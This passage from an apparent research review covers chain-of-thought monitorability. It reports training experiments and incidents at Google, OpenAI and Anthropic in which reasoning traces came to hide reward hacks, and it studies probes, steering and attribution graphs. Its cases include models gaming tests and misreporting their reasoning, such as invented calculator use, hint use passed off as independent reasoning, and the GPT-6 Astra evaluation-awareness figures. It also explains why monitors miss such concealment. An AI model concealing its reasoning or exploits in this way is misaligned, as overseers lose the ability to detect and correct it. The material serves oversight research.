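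The researchers trained OLMo-3-32B with and without the KL penalty, using three random seeds. For every seed, the traces matched the model's behaviour less often with the penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B once in each condition. About 70% of its traces didn't match its behaviour even without the penalty, and nearly all didn't match with it. The penalty made up only 2% to 3% of the total training signal.

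UK AISI's preferred explanation is that a model told not to exploit the tests would rarely write about exploiting them, so the KL penalty pushes the trace back towards describing an honest attempt. The outcome reward doesn't counteract this, because these exploits were simple enough for the model to carry out without writing about them. If an exploit needed written reasoning, UK AISI would expect the outcome reward to outweigh the penalty and keep that reasoning in the trace. In Kaufmann and colleagues' terms, the KL penalty acts as a hidden trace reward that conflicts with the outcome reward.

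When the researchers penalised the code but not the trace, the rate of mismatched traces fell by about half. The mismatch should have disappeared if pressure on the words of the trace fully explained it. The remaining mismatch may be another case of output training spreading to the trace, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

Models whose traces openly described the exploits misbehaved about three times as often as the others on separate tests of harmful or deceptive behaviour. UK AISI suggests that a model that reasons explicitly about cheating may learn the behaviour more deeply and apply it elsewhere. If so, developers could have to choose between a model that is easier to monitor and one that has learned less bad behaviour from a flawed training environment.

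The three exploits were easy and worked on every problem, which is rare in real training environments. UK AISI also doesn't know how widely the leading companies use a KL penalty, although DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, use one or something close to it. UK AISI recommends that any company claiming not to optimise its traces say whether it uses such indirect rewards.

### Training runs in which graders read the trace

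Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported finding training runs in which the reward had depended, or could have depended, on the trace. These reports give some evidence of how much pressure a frontier model's traces can withstand, which small experiments can't show.

#### Google

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) estimates the effect of such exposure from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

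A rough calculation from the reported figures suggests that the number of unmentioned hacks increased. If there were 100 hacks at the start and their number grew by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would have fallen from about 89 to 80. The traces would still have mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks at the end, but a monitor looking for mentions would have missed about four times as many as before. The larger fall in hacking-related words suggests that the remaining mentions also became briefer or less explicit.

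In a similar Google run in which the reward no longer had access to the trace, the rate of hacking-related statements stayed roughly constant. This makes it likely that exposing the trace to the reward caused most of the change in the run where it had access. The comparison matters because traces can fail to mention a hack even when the trace isn't rewarded, as Yan and Hewitt (2026) found in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* when they rewarded outputs that violated the task's instructions.

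#### OpenAI

OpenAI built a system to detect training on traces and scanned its past runs with it. It found that graders had been able to read the traces in some training for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. These graders are language models that score transcripts, and their scores affect the reward. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage. It shared a draft with outside researchers at Redwood Research, who assessed it in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

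OpenAI bases its conclusion on two main findings. First, letting graders read the trace had no easily measured effect on their scores. A grader that could read the trace agreed with one that could not about as often as two graders without access agreed when their prompts differed slightly. Second, models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed roughly the same throughout the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no change in the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

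Redwood Research mostly agrees. It says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would have had about deploying the models. It remains unsure about effects too small or rare for these tests to detect. For example, Redwood considers it plausible that two graders with slightly different prompts would disagree 3% of the time. In that case, the comparison can't rule out that access to the trace changed 1% of the scores.

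The review describes a scenario that would fit all the evidence. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's rollouts. If the trace mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader gave those rollouts a worse score, the pressure would fall on 0.0015% of all rollouts (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The model might learn to leave out such statements while its traces otherwise stayed the same and its monitorability score did not change. Redwood estimates a chance of around 3% that the exposure led the models to suppress signs of misaligned goals or similarly worrying statements.

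In that scenario, the trace would probably still show an attempt to do damage, because only the stray remarks about goals would be missing. Developers would lose early evidence that something was wrong with the model, which is a less immediate problem than an undetected attack. But later models might also leave out such remarks, since OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of old ones.

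OpenAI also ran experiments on how much trace grading it takes to change the traces. All but one involved more affected samples than the training of any released model, and various properties of the traces, such as how confident they sounded, did not change. Redwood finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but doubts that it applies to rare statements about a model's aims, which may change at a different speed during training.

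#### Anthropic

Anthropic has had three such incidents, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*:

| Models | How the exposure arose | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training |
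| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | A separate technical error | About 8% of training episodes |

A reader's comment on the article quotes a statement that the largest exposure affected only graphical interface tasks, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems.

Redwood doesn't report a comparison of Anthropic's traces with and without the exposure, so any estimate of the effect is largely a judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of its researchers, guesses that Claude models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. He thinks this is largely due to Anthropic's training, but not mainly to these accidents. In his view, Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its output, and sometimes reasons in the output, so training on outputs changes the trace too. Examples used to start off the reasoning training may also have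 left some reasoning unstated, which the models then learned to imitate.

The same article says that Anthropic did not rely heavily on traces in its risk assessments, and so had not made protecting them a top priority. It also praises OpenAI for apparently keeping traces out of the reward. OpenAI's scan later showed that it had not done so, which illustrates how little even well-informed outsiders can tell about a company's training from its models' traces.

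### Why the cases differ

The share of rollouts in which a grader can see the trace doesn't reliably indicate the damage. Access matters only if the text of the trace changes the score. In OpenAI's case, it changed the scores too little to measure, while the comparison for Google's run suggests that it changed them considerably. Anthropic's published figure of 8% covers only the extent of the exposure and doesn't show how strongly the graders responded to the traces.

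A weak influence can still add up over a long training run. Redwood estimates that if the trace accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in reward, measured in standard deviations, then training on a billion rollouts changes the trace about as much as training on 100,000 rollouts whose reward depends only on the trace. Redwood derives this estimate from the simplest form of the training update and knows of no strong evidence against it, but frontier companies use more complicated methods. They also don't disclose the size of their runs, so outsiders can't use the small effect OpenAI measured to set an upper limit on the damage.

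The statements at risk also differ from the ones Google counted, which were mentions of hacks and common enough to measure. A statement that appears in one trace in a thousand is much harder to track. Someone who reads 1,000 traces has only a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it even once. Reliably showing that its frequency had halved would take nearly 50,000 traces from before the training and as many from after. If a statement of a goal never appears, we can't tell from the traces alone whether the model lacks that goal or has learned not to mention it.

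Even a careful comparison can miss damage that happened earlier. If developers fine-tuned a model on traces that already left something out, its monitorability score could stay constant throughout the next run because it was too high or too low from the start. Redwood thinks these inherited omissions, and the effects of output training that spread to the trace, are plausibly more important than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. It therefore warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from traces.

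Exposure is much easier to detect than its effects. When 8% of episodes were affected, reading the exact input to the reward for 100 randomly chosen training episodes would have had a more than 99.9% chance of finding at least one exposed trace. For the earlier Anthropic error, which affected under 0.01% of samples, the chance would have been at most 1%. Developers can look for rarer errors by changing only the trace in a finished rollout and checking whether the score changes by more than its usual random variation. Redwood estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches most faulty environments before training.

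## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also look for goals and hints in the network's internal state, whether or not the model writes about them.

### Activations and probes

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In Gemma-2-9B, each of the 42 layers produces 3,584 numbers for every token. A person can't interpret most of these numbers individually.

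A probe is a small classifier that looks for one piece of information in the activations. To build one for yes-or-no questions, researchers run the model on several hundred questions, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and label each example with the answer the model eventually gave. The simplest kind of probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

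p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit the probe by choosing w and b so that it labels the saved examples correctly. With thousands of weights, a probe can memorise a few hundred examples, so researchers test it on new questions. They often report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

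A probe's high accuracy can still mislead if the labels are poor. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a model would ignore an altered step, correct it or follow it. Accuracy was 99.9% when a keyword rule supplied the labels, but fell to 75.0% on the same activations when a language model supplied them. Always predicting the most common outcome would have scored about 67% on the language model's labels. The first probe had mostly learned the quirks of the keyword rule.

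### When the answer becomes readable

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes to find out how early a reasoning model's final answer is present in its activations. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, requires several steps of reasoning. At successive points in each trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

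- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the trace and forced the model to answer, as in Lanham and colleagues' tests.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option the model seemed to favour, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one.

A simple probe that read one token at a time was right 32% of the time on R1's MMLU traces, little better than guessing among four options. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and reads the weighted combination. Its accuracy averaged 88% over all points in the trace.

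On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, while the text reader could not identify it until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. The table compares how quickly their accuracy rose. A value near zero means that the text reader's accuracy rose about as quickly as that of the probe or the forced answers.

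| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is much sharper for R1 than for GPT-OSS. The probes were trained only on MMLU, and on GPQA-Diamond the GPT-OSS probe was right 51% of the time, compared with 68% for the R1 probe. The GPT-OSS probe's readings on GPQA-Diamond are therefore less reliable.

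Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative if the model keeps deliberating in writing when it is already confident of its answer. In one example, R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

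The size of the gap depends partly on Gemini's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" rather than guess early, whereas the probe always had to choose an option. On easy questions, Gemini could probably have predicted R1's answer just by solving the question. The gap therefore measures how late the text shows that R1 has settled on an answer, which matters for monitoring, but not how well an outsider could predict that answer.

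"Performative" may also be too strong a word. A person who is fairly sure of an answer may still usefully check it, even if the check usually confirms the first guess. R1 did this on a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options, so stopping R1 then would have given the wrong answer. At the 38th step, R1 identified the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

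Probes could also decode the answer earlier in larger models. On MMLU, the best probe's average accuracy was 55% for a distilled R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion, and 88% for the full R1. This fits the effect of difficulty in the training experiments, since the same question is easier for a larger model.

#### Changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider", but they appear to change their minds less often when the probe's confidence stays high, which suggests that these phrases are more than a habit. Boppana and colleagues compared traces in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below 90% with the remaining traces. In R1's MMLU traces, Gemini labelled 2.0% of steps as a change of mind in the confident group and 4.5% in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%.

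Expressions of doubt are therefore about twice as common when the activations also suggest doubt. These counts don't support the stronger claim in the paper's abstract that such expressions occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

The timing matched less well. After the probe's confidence in its top answer moved by at least 20 percentage points, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within the next ten steps on MMLU, but not on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS showed a similar rise on MMLU but a fall on GPQA-Diamond. The results changed considerably with a different window length or shift size. So a written "wait" is some evidence that the model was unsure about the question, but weak evidence that it changed its mind at that moment.

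#### Stopping early

A developer can save money by cutting off the last part of a trace if it adds little. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe reached a chosen level of confidence, and used the probe's answer. The probe's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On MMLU, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's headline figures are token savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy.

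A model that normally gets 90% of questions right would get about 87% right if it kept 97% of its accuracy. Most of the text after the cut made no difference to the answer, but in a few cases the answer depended on it.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe can show that information is present in the activations without showing that the model uses it. In the earlier example, a model sorts parcels by whether their number is even. A probe could probably also detect the colour of each parcel's label, since the prompt mentions it, even if the colour had no effect on the model's choice.

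To test whether a piece of information affects the answer, researchers change it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this with five small chat models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning began, separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

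w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result is a direction in the space of activations. It can serve as a probe, and researchers can also add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes:

x′ = x + αw

This is called steering. A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". A large push in any direction can disrupt a model, so Cox and colleagues compared the results with those from pushes of the same size in random directions.

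The direction predicted the final answer very well on questions about anachronisms, with AUCs of at least 0.988. It did worse on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where written reasoning generally helped the models most. Steering along the direction changed the answers more often than random steering did. When the written reasoning stayed coherent under steering, it followed one of two patterns. In some cases, the model made up a fact to support the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, it stated the right facts but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

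These models didn't need the written reasoning to answer the anachronism questions, but it could override the early answer already readable inside the network. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed only 2% to 14% of answers, while replacing it with a misleading argument changed 52% to 78%. The loan model behaved similarly when researchers removed its trace or kept a trace that conflicted with the prompt.

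#### The same test on reasoning models

Cox and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. On the anachronism questions, the probe again had an AUC above 0.9, but steering along its direction had almost no more effect than steering in a random direction. The researchers could decode the answer early, but they could not show that the model used it. They suggest that reasoning training makes a model's answer depend more on the words of its trace.

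The result may instead reflect the steering method. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left GPT-OSS 20B out of their own steering experiments because its mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, needs a different technique.

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to use an external tool such as a weather service. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of the trace, with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. Its accuracy dropped early in the trace and then recovered to nearly 100%. The probe's first prediction matched its last in just over 80% of cases, and in the rest it changed during the reasoning.

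The early probe may have partly detected a property of the prompt. In many of the tasks, none of the available tools suited the request, and activations that represent this mismatch would predict the model's decision even if the model had not yet made it.

Steering gives better evidence. At the strongest settings, it changed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the task and which way it pushed. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, the model normally replied that it couldn't play music. After steering, it noted that the tool only controlled volume, reasoned that the user might want to play the song anyway, and set the volume to 100. Two language models compared the traces in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on this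 set of tasks with the original traces. They most often agreed that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user intentions to justify the call.

But the researchers steered the model throughout the trace, not just before it, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the decision. It doesn't show that the model's state before the first word determined it. Steering also changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions when the model reasoned in writing than when it answered immediately (62% compared with 29% for added tool calls). If the trace were only a justification written after the decision, we would not expect it to make the model easier to steer. Steering may work partly by changing what the model writes, and a longer output also provides more tokens to steer.

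Other attempts at steering have had mixed results. Jia and Mu could use a probe to predict whether a model would follow an altered step, but steering along the probe's direction did not change the model's behavior. Steering along eight directions at once changed the behavior in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the error. *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of a synthetic reasoning task, similarly warns that the direction that best predicts a correct answer may not be the best one for steering. By contrast, *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* reports some success in both detecting and steering faithfulness along directions in the middle and later layers of reasoning models.

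### Tracing how one answer arises

Researchers use probes to look for information they have chosen in advance, and attribution graphs to try to identify which internal steps led to a particular output. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced the version of attribution graphs that most of this work uses.

Many of the artificial neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The method therefore replaces each layer's block of neurons with a transcoder, a separate network that learns to produce the same output from the same input. A sparse autoencoder, another common tool, instead learns to reproduce its own input (*Gemma Scope*, 2024). A transcoder has a very large number of units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, so each is more likely to have a recognisable meaning. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought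 Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), the transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features and keeps only the 128 most active.

The graph connects the features that were active on one prompt. The strength of the arrow from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is how active s was and w(s → t) is its influence on t per unit of activity. A feature with an activity of 3 and an influence of 0.2 contributes 0.6. Researchers label the features by looking at texts that activate them, then remove the weak connections. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, they check it by suppressing features in the original model and seeing whether its output changes as predicted.

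*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that the model had used an intermediate step without writing it down.

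They also examined three cases in which the model did write out its steps. In the first, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as it had written. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.

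In the third case, the user asked for the same cosine as one step in a longer problem and said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. After finding the cosine, the model had to multiply it by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. The true value is about 0.755. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer suggested by the user, the model's written steps led to the new answer. In the square-root problem, a suggested answer didn't change the result.

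This is unusually direct evidence that a model can work backwards from a suggested answer, then write the steps as if it had worked forwards. But Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples with a good idea of what they would find. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the computation. It also doesn't explain how the model's attention works, so it can't show why the model used the suggested answer.

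#### Later tools

Researchers have since tried to turn such case studies into general tests. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds a small graph for each sentence of a trace and compares it with the written reasoning to find discrepancies. Anthropic used attribution graphs and other interpretability methods when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, a much later model than 3.5 Haiku.

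One of these other methods describes activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. According to a post with the same title, the researchers used the method to find cases in which Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed these findings by other means.

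That confirmation matters because the descriptions share some weaknesses with reasoning traces. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the activation, but the second model might recover that information from words that a person would misread.

### When training changes the network

Developers often have interpretability tools for one version of a model and want to use them on the next. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tested whether this works on a model they had trained to conceal its use of hints. They used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter chat model, on multiple-choice questions with hints in the prompt. It learned to answer 98% of questions correctly with hints, compared with 38% without. Its traces never mentioned the hints and gave plausible but invented reasoning instead.

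They then applied transcoders trained on the original Gemma to the retrained model. Where a transcoder could no longer reproduce the network's activations, they took this as a sign that training had added new computation. Most of it was in layers 20 to 23. They found two features that were active on every prompt they tested but never in the original model, and suggested that these might help hide the hints.

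The method had trouble separating the use of hints from harmless changes, such as a new answer format. The part of the signal specific to hints was about a tenth the size of the total change from training. This also weakens Singhal and Kumar's conclusion that the mechanism conceals any hint regardless of its content. They take as proof that the pattern of errors was almost the same whether the hint was right or wrong (a correlation of 0.971). But if most of the change has nothing to do with hints, the two patterns would look alike however the model handled them. The two new features could also reflect the new format.

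Lindsey and colleagues ran a more specific comparison on another retrained model. Its training had taught it to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score AI responses, and had penalised it for mentioning them. They trained a new transcoder on the altered model instead of reusing an old one. One feature, which represented these biases, was active on all 100 short messages formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of them without that format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would add an unnecessary rhyme after a poem, one of the supposed biases, from about 48% to 12%.

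The same features had less influence on another of the biases, recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient. Ordinary cooking features contributed most to the answer "chocolate", probably because training had directly rewarded chocolate in recipes. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they had some influence, but the model had also learned to favour chocolate independently of them.

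## Measurements on frontier models from one generation to the next

Probes and attribution graphs require access to a network's internals, and most of the controlled training runs used small models. To follow frontier models from one release to the next, developers and government evaluators mainly use three simpler measurements:

- monitorability, or how well a reader of the traces can predict a known property of the model's behaviour
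- no-trace capability, or how hard a problem the model can solve without writing any reasoning
- controllability, or how far the model can change its trace when a user asks it to

In 2025 the results were mostly reassuring. By the end of 2026, all three measurements had changed in ways that make reasoning traces less useful to a monitor.

### What a monitor gains from reading traces

In December 2025, OpenAI presented 13 evaluations of monitorability, covering 24 task environments. In each one, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The evaluations are of three types:

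- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
- A process test uses problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
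- An outcome-property test concerns something the researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

The score, which Xiong and colleagues used, is the share of true cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that flags a random fraction f of all cases scores f(1 − f), which is at most 0.25, so a score slightly above that is poor.

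In intervention tests, as in other hint tests, some answers would have changed by chance even without the intervention. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released part of the test suite in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and added a filter based on cross-fitting to make the scores less sensitive to this noise. Cross-fitting uses one part of the data to choose which questions to keep and another part to calculate the score, so a chance result can't both select a question and count towards the score.

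Most of the frontier models OpenAI tested were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors that read the trace did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final output. For instance, if a model does badly on a task, its actions rarely show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose, but its trace might. Monitors also gained more from extra thinking time when they could read the trace. On one test of sycophancy, though, monitorability was very low, so a good average can hide kinds of behaviour that traces seldom reveal.

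When OpenAI set a model to reason for longer, the monitor usually did better. This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's finding that traces that left out a hint were longer than traces that mentioned it, because OpenAI changed the reasoning setting, while Anthropic compared different traces at a single setting. At a single setting, a hard question may both lengthen the trace and make the model more likely to rely on the hint.

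OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. The answers helped monitors, but monitors improved more when they could also read the new trace the model wrote before replying. Young's comparison of traces and answers found a similar gap between what models write in each.

#### Reinforcement learning and model size

OpenAI also tracked monitorability over two of its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little, much as Xiong and colleagues later found with small models. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not materially reduce monitorability. It warned that these were only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect. Checkpoints within a run share the same pretraining, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a new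 generation starts from a better pretrained model.

To study the effect of pretraining, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and code. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen inside the network. OpenAI therefore compared the models at equal capability by letting the smaller ones reason for longer.

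A small model that reasoned at length could come close to the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. Choosing the small model means using more computation or accepting slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. But the direction of the trend suggests that developers could regain some monitorability by choosing smaller models for sensitive work.

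### Low control in March 2026

Traces would also be much less useful to monitors if models could choose what to put in them. Deliberate concealment is hard to test for. According to the post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, current models seem to have little reason to conceal anything, and a model that does have something to conceal may still fail to conceal it because it is unreliable or honestly reports what it is doing.

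The researchers therefore tested something easier: whether a model can follow a harmless instruction about its trace while solving a real problem. Their test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks that pair questions from existing benchmarks with instructions such as reasoning only in lowercase letters. The score is the share of traces that comply.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported scores between 0.1% and 15.4% for 13 reasoning models. The models usually understood the instruction. They often remarked in the trace that they were breaking it, but continued to do so. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly.

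Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought than smaller ones, though the gains shrank as size increased. Control fell when models reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also reduced it by more than a factor of ten in a seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3. OpenAI judged that control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but did not know why it was low or whether it would stay low. The company began reporting the measure for each new frontier model as an early warning.

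### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came six months later in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety-testing report published with the model. Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight kinds of instruction that OpenAI reported.

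The comparison uses traces of similar length because a single violation can break an instruction, and a longer trace has more sentences where one could occur. If a model complies in each sentence with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it will comply throughout a 50-sentence trace about 61% of the time and throughout a 200-sentence trace about 13% of the time. Astra tends to write shorter traces than Sol, so ignoring length would have exaggerated the difference in compliance between them.

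Astra was also less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol on the 2025 test suite, which OpenAI had since extended. With Sol as the monitor, Astra's traces scored lower than Sol's at most lengths. Most of the gap came from short traces that left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed, and Astra produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. On several tests, the gap mostly closed once the traces were long enough.

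The gap did not close in two environments. In one, made up of health questions in which the patient offers an opinion, that opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent reason in its traces. Models in smaller experiments similarly used a hint without mentioning it. The extra length of Astra's traces did not solve the problem here.

But Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Partly for this reason, monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra, so the improvement in its answers didn't make up for its poorer traces.

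Some of the differences came from the monitor. In one coding test, Sol described a workaround openly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra called the same kind of workaround ordinary restructuring of the code. The monitor caught fewer of Astra's cases. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as clear evidence of deliberate concealment. On longer traces from the same test, Astra scored slightly higher than Sol because the monitor wrongly flagged some of Sol's honest solutions, which contained suspicious-looking experiments.

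A model that misbehaves less also produces fewer cases of misbehaviour to measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks. Under OpenAI's reporting rule, an outcome-property result can be based on as few as three positive cases. With three cases, one miss lowers the share caught from 100% to 67%.

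Models may also behave well because they recognise a test. In tests by Apollo Research, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of its traces, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. These percentages include only awareness that the models wrote down, so they may be too low for a model that writes less.

### Why control rose after falling

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the whole training process at OpenAI. They found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Earlier results, from March, had suggested that further training reduces this control.

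Trace length may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning often makes traces longer, as it did for R1-Zero, and longer traces are harder to control. OLMo-3's score could therefore have fallen even if the model got no worse at following the instruction in a given sentence. Astra's increase, however, remains among traces of equal length.

The training also differed greatly. The OLMo-3 run trained a small model only on mathematics problems, which give a model no practice in following instructions about how it writes. A frontier run covers many more kinds of task and starts from a much stronger model. Developers also sometimes fine-tune new models on the outputs of older ones, so control learned in one generation could pass to the next. No one has yet tested any of these explanations directly. The two findings are compatible if the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the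 model and the data.

OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning trace increased during reinforcement learning, more than it had in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders reading the trace did not cause the increase, and quite confident that changes in architecture did not cause the difference from earlier models. Astra's capability without a trace also rose as its control did. That correlation doesn't establish a cause, but we would expect it if a model can more easily rearrange words it doesn't need.

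The March study gives this idea some support. The post *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* reports that models have slightly more control on easy tasks. The researchers think models can do these tasks without written reasoning, so they are free to change what they write. On such tasks, a monitor depends on the model's habit of writing down what it is doing.

### Better prediction and harder problems without a trace

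Improvements in pretraining seem to be a main source of no-trace capability. Researchers often summarise the quality of a pretrained model by its perplexity on a body of text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model assigned to each actual token, given the ones before it. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the tokens better. If a model assigns three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options.

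Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a written chain of thought, and that some architectural changes also help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives further evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity correlates strongly with how capable the models built from it are without a chain of thought.

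Pretraining offers a simple explanation. When the training text contains "17 × 24 = 408" with no working, the model can predict "408" only by recalling it or calculating it inside the network. Pretraining therefore rewards the model for doing internally whatever a writer left out. Much text has such gaps, from unexplained conclusions to the answers at the back of a textbook, and a model that fills more of them will have a lower perplexity.

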